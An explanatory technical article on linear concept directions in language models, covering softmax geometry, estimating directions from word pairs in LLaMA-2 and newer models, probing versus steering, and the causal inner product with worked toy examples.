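# Linear Concept Directions in Language Models: The Causal Inner Product and the Limits of Logit Differences

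## How a language model turns vectors into word probabilities

A linear concept direction is a direction in a language model's vector space that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as male versus female or English versus French. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts this way. If it is true, researchers can detect or change a concept inside a model with elementary linear algebra. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

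Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They defined concept directions from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", proposed the causal inner product to measure angles between those directions, and used the directions to change the output of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They measured the change by differences between logits, the raw scores a model gives to words. The same three researchers and Todd Nief later objected in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) that such differences are not probabilities. Both the proposal and the objection concern the last step of a language model's computation, which turns vectors into probabilities.

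### The softmax step

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. LLaMA-2, for example, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The model generates text by sampling a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

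The calculation uses two kinds of vector. The network computes a context vector, λ, from the text so far, and the output layer stores a token vector, γ(y), for each token y. The papers call λ an embedding and γ(y) an unembedding. The token vectors stay fixed after training. In the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, both kinds of vector have 4,096 coordinates and there are 32,000 tokens, so the token vectors contain about 131 million numbers in total.

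The logit of token y is λ·γ(y): multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Park and colleagues write this in their 2026 paper as

P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ(y) − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y′)).

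The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary, and the logarithm is natural. A(λ) is the log-normalizer, or normalizer for short. Its value is the same for every token and depends on all of their logits.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because the log normalizer rises by that constant too (*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, 2026). Shifting every token vector by a vector β changes every logit by λ·β, so the probabilities stay the same and the origin of the token space is arbitrary. Only differences between token vectors affect the probabilities, which is why the 2023 paper defines its geometry on differences.

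### A toy model with five tokens

A model with two dimensions and five tokens is small enough to check by hand. Its tokens are "king", "queen", "King", "Queen" and a neutral token that belongs to no male/female pair. The context vector is λ = (−1, −1).

| Token | Token vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.775 |
| queen | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.1353 | 0.105 |
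| King | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.1353 | 0.105 |
| Queen | (3, 1) | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.014 |
| neutral | (6.5, 0.5) | −7 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |

The exponentials add up to 1.2899, so A(λ) = log 1.2899 = 0.2546, and the probability of "king" is exp(0 − 0.2546) = 0.775.

"King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in gender. The step from "king" to "queen" is (2, 0), and so is the step from "King" to "Queen". The step for capitalization is (1, 1), both from "king" to "King" and from "queen" to "Queen". In a real model, such steps are only approximately parallel. The neutral token has a large first coordinate, so its logit rises by 6.5 for each unit added to the first coordinate of λ, whereas the logit of "queen" rises by 2.

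### Why the normalizer cancels

Comparing two tokens removes the normalizer. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

log [P(queen | λ) / P(king | λ)] = (λ·γ(queen) − A(λ)) − (λ·γ(king) − A(λ)) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on their logit difference. In the toy model, this difference is (−1, −1)·(2, 0) = −2, so "queen" is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as probable as "king". This matches the ratio of their probabilities in the table, 0.105/0.775. The capitalized pair has the same logit difference because its step is the same. If we know that the next token is either "king" or "queen", we can also calculate the probability of "queen" from the logit difference alone. It is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

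The cancellation makes concept directions mathematically tractable because a logit difference, unlike a probability, is linear in λ. But it also means the difference doesn't depend on any other token. Adding a sixth token to the vocabulary would lower the probabilities of both "king" and "queen" and would leave their logit difference at −2. The 2026 objection to logit differences starts from this fact.

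### Inner product, covariance and KL divergence

An inner product takes two vectors from the same space and returns a number, and it defines lengths and angles in that space. Every inner product on this kind of space has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. When M is the identity matrix, this is the dot product. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, so orthogonality depends on M. Under the dot product, the toy model's gender step (2, 0) and capitalization step (1, 1) have inner product 2 and are 45 degrees apart. If M instead has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the same two steps are orthogonal, although the model's tokens and probabilities are unchanged.

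The covariance matrix of a set of vectors describes how they spread out. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how two coordinates vary together. If the five token vectors count equally, their covariance matrix has rows (5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2). The neutral token accounts for nearly two thirds of that 5. If each token instead counts in proportion to its current probability, the variance of the first coordinate drops to 0.55, because the neutral token has almost no probability. The 2023 paper weights the tokens equally, while the 2026 paper weights them by probability.

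For comparing whole distributions the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. It is large when the first distribution gives substantial probability to a token that the second makes very unlikely. If P is the toy model's prediction and Q is the prediction at λ = (0, 0), where all logits are zero and each token has probability 0.2, then D(P ‖ Q) is 0.87 and D(Q ‖ P) is 1.65. More than two thirds of the larger figure comes from the neutral token, which has probability 0.2 under Q and only 0.0007 under P.

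For softmax distributions the KL divergence also has a form in terms of the normalizer, which Park and colleagues take as the starting point of their 2026 paper:

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

Here ∇A(λ), the slope of A at λ, equals the average token vector under the current prediction, which is (0.36, 0.12) in the toy model. The formula is the true value of A at λ′ minus the estimate from following a straight line with that slope from λ. At λ′ = (0, 0), the true value is log 5 = 1.61 and the estimate is 0.74, so the difference is the 0.87 found above.

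### Vectors to add and functions to read with

A list of 4,096 numbers can be added to a context vector λ, which changes the vector, or used as the coefficients w of a linear function w·λ, which returns a score and leaves λ unchanged. The logit of y is a score of this second kind, with γ(y) as the coefficients.

Displacements and linear functions can both be written as lists of numbers, but they behave differently under a change of units. Suppose we record the first coordinate of every context vector in units a tenth as large, so that 1 becomes 10. A displacement of (1, 0) becomes (10, 0), while a linear function with coefficients (1, 0) has to become (0.1, 0) to return the same scores. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, had to account for this difference when they transferred directions from one language model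 to another. They fitted a linear map from the first model's vectors to the second's and a separate map back. They then used the forward map to transfer displacements and the transpose of the map back to transfer linear functions.

Adding the coefficients of a linear function to a context vector is nevertheless standard practice. In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues call this a "type mismatch" and regard it as valid only when the geometry is Euclidean, meaning the ordinary dot product is the right inner product.

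### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that researchers had meant at least three things by the claim that a concept has a linear representation. The oldest meaning is that the differences between paired words all lie along one line, called a common subspace. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of an early neural language model. Adding a single gender vector to "king" should therefore give a vector close to "queen".

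The usual test was the analogy. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. The results depended heavily on the questions. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) judged the standard test flawed and separated two properties. One is whether steps from countries to capitals point roughly the same way, which they may do even when the pairs are wrong, as in France–London and China–Ottawa. The other is whether correctly matched pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, follow a regular transformation. They concluded that several popular sets of word vectors do encode linguistic regularities, which supports the early finding in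 a weaker form than the famous example suggests.

A concept can also be linear in the sense that a probe detects it. A probe is a linear function of the context vector that predicts whether the concept is present, usually through

P(concept present | λ) = σ(w·λ + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Researchers learn w and b from labelled examples, such as texts about to continue in French and texts about to continue in English. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how they define the concept. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained probes on a model of the board game Othello and, according to the survey, got 62–75% accuracy when the probes distinguished black pieces from white. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

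The remaining sense is a steering vector, which one adds to the model's internal vector to change a concept in the output, for example from English to French. The 2023 paper's definition also requires that the added vector leave other concepts unchanged.

It was not clear why these three should coincide. Veitch said in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that they "a priori do not obviously have anything to do with each other". One reason is that they involve different vectors. Differences between paired words are differences between token vectors, whereas a probe reads context vectors and a steering vector shifts them. A probe can also pick up a concept other than the intended one. If French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender too and still predict well on similar data. A concept may also have a probe but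 no word pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, for which researchers found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, although no word pairs with it as "queen" does with "king". They add that detecting a concept shows only that the information is present, and that an intervention is needed to establish whether the model uses it to produce its output.

Measurements on recent models show that the best direction for detecting a concept (probing) is not always the best for changing the model's output (steering). Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it at a layer a little before the middle of each network. They compared a range of directions, from one adjusted for the spread of the examples to the plain difference between the average vectors of texts with and without the concept. They held the side effect of steering constant,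 measuring it as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated sentences before and after steering. The best probe ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time. For truthfulness, steering along that probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the plain difference. For sentiment, it did about as well as the plain difference, but a direction between the two did better. The tests covered two concepts at intermediate layers, so they do not contradict a theorem about the final layer, but they are evidence against assuming that a good probe also steers well.

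At the final layer, the normalizer cancels in the ratio of two words' probabilities, which gives one link between concept directions and probes. If all the pairs for a concept share a direction, each pair's logit difference is a positive multiple of the dot product of λ with that direction, so the direction is automatically a probe for choosing within a pair. Lee and colleagues object that this covers only a special case, because an ordinary probe learns its coefficients from labelled examples and may not arrive at the same ones.

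The link does not yet specify which vector to add to λ to change a concept. In the toy model, the dot product of λ with (2, 0) gives the logit difference between "queen" and "king". Adding (1, 0), which points the same way as (2, 0), raises that difference by 2 but also raises the difference between "King" and "king" by 1, so it changes capitalization along with gender. Adding (1, −1) raises the first difference by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The vector that changes only gender therefore points 45 degrees away from the one used to measure it. The 2023 paper uses the causal inner product to get from one to the other.

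## Estimating a concept direction from pairs of words

In a real model, the steps for different pairs only roughly agree, so no single pair gives the direction of a concept. Estimating the direction requires choosing the pairs of words that belong to the concept, combining their steps, and checking that the steps agree more than they would by chance.

### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

In 2023 Park and colleagues described a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, a writer can translate a sentence from English to French without changing its meaning, or change its subject from a man to a woman without changing the language. Formally, a concept W is a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. They considered only concepts with two values, 0 and 1, and wrote them with an arrow, as in male⇒female. The order determines the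 sign of the direction, so female⇒male has the opposite sign.

Each concept has a set of counterfactual pairs (Y(0), Y(1)), such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). Park and colleagues assumed that the value of the concept can be read from a word with certainty, so that "king" always means W = 0. This let them specify a concept by listing its pairs. But two researchers with different lists may be studying different concepts under the same name. Lee and colleagues give gender as an example. The 2023 experiments change masculine nouns to feminine ones, whereas Anthropic, in its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, studied gender bias in sentences about, for example, a nurse.

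Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined word. English⇒French and male⇒female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since one of the four words would have to be French and Russian at once.

The direction of a concept in token-vector space is a vector γ̄ such that, for every counterfactual pair,

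γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄, with α > 0.

This is Definition 2.1 of the 2023 paper. It requires every step to lie in the cone of γ̄, which is the set of positive multiples of γ̄. Requiring only that the steps lie on a common line would also admit a pair whose step points backwards. The definition does not fix the length of γ̄, since 3γ̄ satisfies it whenever γ̄ does.

### Why the direction is a probe

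Because the normalizer cancels within a pair, the log-odds of the second word against the first are

log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ·γ̄.

The last step uses the definition of γ̄. This proves Theorem 2.2, that the direction acts as a linear probe for the choice within a pair.

The factor α depends on the word pair but not on the context. In the toy model, let γ̄ = (1, 0). The step from "king" to "queen" is (2, 0), so α = 2. If we added "actor" and "actress" with a step of (3, 0), their α would be 3. At λ = (−1, −1), the log-odds are −2 for "queen" and −3 for "actress", so their probabilities within their pairs are 0.12 and 0.05. The same direction predicts both choices, but the log-odds change faster for the pair with the larger α.

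The formula has no constant term, unlike an ordinary probe, which has the offset b. The log-odds for every pair therefore change sign at the same place, λ·γ̄ = 0. If the definition held exactly, a model that gave "queen" a higher probability than "king" in some context would also have to give "actress" a higher probability than "actor" there. This is implausible when the context is a sentence about the strongest piece in chess. In practice, each pair's step is αγ̄ plus a remainder r, so the log-odds are αλ·γ̄ + λ·r. The direction is a good probe for a pair only when λ·r is small compared with αλ·γ̄.

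Park and colleagues suggested in 2023 that γ̄ could be seen as an ideal probe, because it does not pick up correlations from a training set of texts. In their 2026 paper, they still defined concepts with counterfactual pairs but built their probes from the average context vectors of contrasting texts. They wrote that it is generally unclear what makes a probe ideal or how to find one.

### The procedure

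The 2023 estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect pairs of words that differ in the concept, and keep those in which both words are single tokens.
2. Subtract the token vector of Y(0) from that of Y(1) for each pair, and average the differences.
3. Divide the average by its length. Park and colleagues measured length with the causal inner product, the subject of the next section.
4. For each pair, repeat steps 2 and 3 without it, and project the pair's own difference onto the resulting direction.

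Leaving the pair out in step 4 matters most when there are few pairs. Suppose the differences for n pairs were equal in length and orthogonal to one another, and so had nothing in common. Each would still have a cosine of 1/√n with the average of all n, because it is part of that average. With four pairs, the cosine would be 0.5, which looks like substantial agreement, but it would be zero if the pair were left out of the average.

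The average in step 2 equals the average vector of the Y(1) words minus the average vector of the Y(0) words, so it doesn't depend on how the words are matched. The mismatched pairs "king"–"actress" and "actor"–"queen" give the same direction as the correct pairs. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar drew a similar distinction between a shared direction and a regular transformation of correctly matched pairs. Good matching is still useful because it keeps the two lists alike in everything except the concept, but the estimated direction is not itself evidence that the model has matched the words.

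### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues applied the procedure to LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts and 641 pairs in total. For 18 of the concepts, the pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection built for testing word analogies. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for another eight, including the four language concepts, and a list of world capitals supplied the last. The number of usable pairs varied widely:

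| Concept | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 |
| verb⇒past tense | accept, accepted | 47 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 |
| French⇒Spanish | année, año | 35 |
| frequent⇒infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 |
| country⇒capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| thing⇒part | bus, seats | 13 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 |

For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words onto each direction. For every concept except thing⇒part, 26 of the 27, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction estimated from the other pairs substantially better than the random pairs did. A shortage of pairs does not fully explain the exception, because pronoun⇒possessive succeeded with only four. One possible reason is that a thing such as a bus has many parts, which relate to it in different ways,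 while a country such as Austria has one capital.

Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat because two random words can differ in almost any respect, and most directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to any given one. The test is good evidence that the pairs for a concept have something in common, but it cannot establish that they share only that concept.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a direction estimated from words works as a probe on ordinary text. They took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, which were not translations of each other. The passages varied randomly in length, and each ended just before a word with a known translation, such as "musique" or "música". The dot product of the context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction should be negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, and the histograms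 showed this pattern. The male⇒female direction did not distinguish the two languages.

This result goes beyond Theorem 2.2, which covers only the choice within a pair, because it shows that a direction estimated from 35 pairs carries over to passages on arbitrary subjects. But French is easy to tell from Spanish, and the next word in each passage was of the same kind as the words used to estimate the direction. A concept with fewer signs in the text would be harder to detect.

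### Newer models

These results are from 2023 and cover one model, whose training text was about 90% English. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence from one language model may not apply to another with different data or architecture. They propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. By that standard, the LLaMA-2 experiments support 26 claims about the model's output layer.

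Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated the procedure on three small open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-4B. They tested 28 contrasts among four Germanic and four Romance languages, plus three other concepts from BATS. The leave-one-out test again separated counterfactual pairs from random ones. The separation was clean for simple concepts such as male⇒female and partial for most language contrasts. It was weakest for closely related or underrepresented languages, though Dutch–Swedish, for example, was still better than chance.

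Marinov and colleagues also repeated the Wikipedia test. Directions involving French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, while male⇒female and German⇒English did not. Italian⇒Portuguese also separated them to some extent, although neither language was in the test. They attribute this to structure that related languages share. So a probe's success does not establish which concept it detects, even when the probe comes from word pairs. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study does not show how well the method works on languages such as Chinese or Arabic. The procedure also needs a model's token vectors, so outside researchers can run it only on models whose weights are public.

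The kind of relation also seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues, as reported by Lee and colleagues, searched GPT-J and OLMo 7B for linear maps from the vector of one thing to the vector of a related one. They found such maps for relations whose members often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations, such as company and CEO. A linear map is more flexible than a single direction, so a common direction is unlikely where no such map exists.

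### When tokens are not words

The method requires both words in a pair to be single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" in two, so there is no vector γ(princess), and Park and colleagues discarded such pairs. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for most language models, fewer than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a lexical database covering many languages, are single tokens. This figure exaggerates the problem for common English words because the database also contains rare words and whole expressions. But the single-token requirement excludes nearly all the words for some concepts. For instance, words related to vegetarianism, such as "meatless" and "herbivore", take several tokens each.

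Theorem 2.2 does not extend to these words. The model chooses "prin" from one context vector, λ₁, and "cess" from another, λ₂. If "prince" is a single token, the log-odds of "princess" against "prince" are

λ₁·(γ(prin) − γ(prince)) + λ₂·γ(cess) − A(λ₂).

The normalizer for λ₁ has cancelled but the one for λ₂ remains, so the expression is no longer linear in the context vectors.

Valois and colleagues proposed representing a word as the ordered list of its token vectors, which they call a frame, and a concept as a kind of average over such lists. The order matters because Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad". On models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families, words had positive projections onto their own concepts, and random lists had projections near zero. This is weaker evidence than the leave-one-out test, because each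 concept's average includes the words they compared with it. They also found that the token vectors are linearly independent in over 99% of words, but this is little evidence of how the models treat words, because a few vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always independent.

A token can also have several uses. The French words "bas" (low) and "est" (east, but also "is") are tokens in LLaMA-2, and the model also uses them to begin "basalt", "basin", "estuary" and "estrogen". Each token has one vector for all its uses. Park and colleagues could not filter out such cases, which they said add a lot of noise to the results.

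Averaging over more pairs reduces noise that differs from pair to pair, but not differences that recur in every pair. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces and playing cards. Averaging reduces the effect of those extra differences because pairs such as "actor" and "actress" don't share them. It doesn't remove capitalization from a French⇒German direction estimated from noun pairs such as "ami" and "Freund", because German capitalizes all its nouns. Both the 2023 study and Marinov and colleagues found overlap between the capitalization direction and directions involving German. Similarly, "terrible" is rarer than "bad" but also stronger, so pairs like this one may mix frequency with intensity.

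### Concepts without word pairs

Truthfulness and sycophancy have no list of word pairs. Any word can appear in a true sentence or a false one, including as the last word. Lee and colleagues note that later work by Park's group extended the framework to categories such as mammals within animals without using pairs, but this doesn't cover truthfulness.

The usual substitute is the difference between the average internal vectors of texts with and without the concept. Like the average in step 2, it includes every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to the concept. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem for abstention, where a model declines to answer. Earlier researchers had taken the two sets of prompts from separately collected datasets, which could differ in much besides whether the model should answer. The 2026 paper instead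 uses counterfactual pairs of whole prompts, which share a template and differ only in the part that should cause the model to abstain. For example, to make a question ambiguous, one can remove a qualifier or replace the subject with a name that has several meanings.

### Concept or preferred answer?

Even when the texts are matched, a confound remains in the model itself. A capable model usually gives correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a direction that separates the two may represent either correctness or the probability the model assigns to an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities. They call the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer its basin, and the total probability of those continuations its mass. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the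 masses from the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

They trained probes for correctness on internal vectors of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models, using three question sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench. In one condition, the training pairs were those in which the correct answer's mass exceeded the wrong answer's by the most. In the other, the wrong answer had the larger mass. Both conditions used correct labels and trained the probes to score correct answers higher. They compared the probes, on the same held-out questions, with a baseline that picks the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token. For all twelve combinations of model and question set, probes from the first condition chose the correct answer more often than the baseline, and probes from the second chose it less often.

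In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target. On ARC-Challenge, these probes picked the correct answer for 70–83% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 50–65% for the baseline. A probe can therefore appear to detect correctness well even if it saw no correct answers in training.

The same ambiguity affected steering. Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B's internal vectors. The added vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

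These results are strong evidence that probes for correctness can pick up the model's preference instead, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader thesis that preference organizes such directions. The training pairs in the second condition set correctness against preference as sharply as possible, so a probe that follows the stronger signal would fail there even if the model also had a separate direction for correctness. The effect was also smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a probe for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose the correct answer 79% of the time after training in the first condition and 71% after training in the second.

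Yu and colleagues did not test directions from word pairs, and they accept the 2023 work as controlled evidence of linear structure. For these directions, Theorem 2.2 equates α λ·γ̄ with the log-odds of two possible outputs, so the French⇒Spanish direction measures whether the model is about to write Spanish rather than French. In the Wikipedia test, this matches the language of the passage because a model normally continues a French text in French. If the prompt is a French text followed by a request for a Spanish translation, the next word and the passage are in different languages, and the theorem covers only the language of the next word.

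## Choosing an inner product for concept directions

A set of word pairs gives a concept direction in the space of token vectors. Researchers also need an inner product to measure the angle between two such directions or to turn one into a steering vector. The usual choice is the dot product, which takes the model's coordinates as they are. In 2023 Park and colleagues pointed out that training gives those coordinates no special status. They proposed choosing an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently.

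### Why training does not fix an inner product

Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace the token vectors and context vectors by

g(y) = Aγ(y) + β and l = A⁻ᵀλ,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logits are

l·g(y) = λᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ·γ(y) + λᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for γ and λ as for g and l.

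The angles do change. In the toy model, let β be zero and let A have rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The context vector changes from (−1, −1) to (−1, −2), and the token vectors change as follows:

| Token | Old vector | New vector | Logit (old and new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 |
| King | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Queen | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | −4 |
| neutral | (6.5, 0.5) | (6, 0.5) | −7 |

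The gender step is still (2, 0), but the capitalization step is now (0, 1), so the angle between them grows from 45 to 90 degrees. If A instead shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth, the capitalization step becomes (1, 0.1) and the angle falls below 6 degrees. With a suitable A, the angle can be anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees.

Taking the dot product after changing coordinates by A is the same as using a different inner product before the change, because (Au)·(Av) = uᵀ(AᵀA)v. For the matrix in the table, AᵀA has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). This is the M that made the toy model's two steps orthogonal earlier. Every inner product has a matrix of the form AᵀA for some A, so choosing an inner product amounts to choosing coordinates.

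Suppose that a model's context vectors span the whole space, and that the differences between its token vectors do too. Suppose also that a second model has the same number of dimensions and gives the same probabilities for every text. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show in *All or None* that the two models' vectors then differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift, as above. If the first model's vectors do not span the space, some of their components never affect a logit. Those components can differ arbitrarily between the two models, so steps that are parallel in one may not be parallel in the other.

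Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much such changes matter. "Gauge freedom" is a physics term for changes of description that leave everything observable the same. Cain took a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the next layer. The logits changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error, while the cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Roughly eight of each vector's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. In a small image classifier, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave 37% of the images a different nearest neighbour.

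The predictions had to stay the same, so these experiments measure the size of the effect, not whether it exists. The size depends on the matrix, and a real training run might never produce coordinates as distorted as these. Cain adds that the normalization layers in large transformers may limit the possible coordinates. Marconato and colleagues also suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the dot product captures some of the structure of meaning in LLaMA-2, even though the training objective does not determine the dot product. Such a preference for some models could explain this. Because of the argument from equal probabilities, the dot product has no general justification, but it may still work in a particular model.

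### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

Some claims about directions do not depend on the inner product at all. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should state which changes of coordinates their claims survive. A group, in this sense, is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and its action specifies how they change the object under study. Applied to concept directions, their classification gives:

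| Claim | Changes it survives |
|---|---|
| The steps for several word pairs are parallel | Any invertible matrix, and a shift |
| A probe gives one text a higher score than another | Any invertible matrix, and a shift |
| Three directions lie in one plane | Any invertible matrix, and a shift |
| Two directions are orthogonal or have a cosine of 0.3 | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, and a shift |
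| A steering vector has a length of 5 | Rotation, reflection, and a shift |

The definition of a concept direction and the theorem that it acts as a probe hold in any coordinates, provided the probe's coefficients change with the coordinates so that its scores stay the same. Marconato and colleagues prove a related result: the steps for two word pairs are parallel, in the components that affect the logits, exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context. The model's probabilities therefore determine whether a concept direction exists, but they determine the angle between two concept directions only if the inner product also comes from those probabilities.

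Turning a probe into a steering vector also requires an inner product. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting the coefficients of a linear function into a nonzero displacement gives the same displacement in every coordinate system. For example, the function that returns the first coordinate of λ doesn't change when we double the second coordinate or add a multiple of the first coordinate to the second, so the corresponding displacement can't change either. Only displacements of the form (a, 0) stay the same when we double the second coordinate, and adding the first coordinate to the second turns (a, 0) into (a, a), so the displacement must be zero.

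The same freedom affects steering at earlier layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers replacing a layer's vectors h with Ah and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate. Adding v in the original model then gives the same outputs as adding Av in the changed one, although v and Av generally point in different directions.

Yao and colleagues discuss the objection that training produces one specific set of parameters, so the angles in that model are facts about it even if other coordinates would have worked equally well. They accept this, but say that such facts describe the parameters and the training run, not the function the model computes. Generalizing from them requires showing that they are stable across training runs. This may not matter much for steering one model, because the outputs will show whether a vector works. It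 matters more when a right angle between two directions is the only evidence for a claim such as "this model represents gender and language independently".

### The causal inner product

Since training does not supply an inner product, Park and colleagues added a principle of their own. Definition 3.1 of the 2023 paper calls an inner product on differences between token vectors a causal inner product, written ⟨·,·⟩_C, if

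⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. Male⇒female and English⇒French should be orthogonal, for example, but the definition places no requirement on English⇒French and English⇒Russian, which are not causally separable.

A causal inner product may not exist. A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so an inner product on LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space could satisfy the definition exactly for at most 4,096 concepts that are all causally separable from one another. Cain notes that a neural network can have more features than dimensions, so that the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If causally separable concepts also outnumber the dimensions at the output layer, their directions can be at best approximately orthogonal.

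The main reason to want this inner product is that it yields steering vectors. Let λ̄_W be the vector to add to λ in order to change concept W. By the probe theorem, adding cλ̄_W changes the log-odds within a word pair for concept Z by cα λ̄_W·γ̄_Z, where α is the positive factor for that pair. To raise W and leave Z alone, λ̄_W has to satisfy

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

for every Z that is causally separable from W.

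Theorem 3.2 gives a vector that does this. If M is the matrix of a causal inner product, then, up to a positive factor,

λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W.

To prove this, we take the dot product of Mγ̄_W with each concept direction. With γ̄_W, it is ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_W⟩_C, which is positive because it is a squared length. With γ̄_Z, it is ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C, which is zero by definition. In the toy model, the M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) turns the gender step (2, 0) into (2, −2), which points the same way as (1, −1), the vector that changes gender without changing capitalization.

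Multiplying by M turns the coefficients of a linear function of λ into a displacement of λ. Mathematicians call this conversion the Riesz isomorphism. Adding γ̄_W directly to λ amounts to assuming that M is the identity, a type mismatch that Park and colleagues criticized in 2026.

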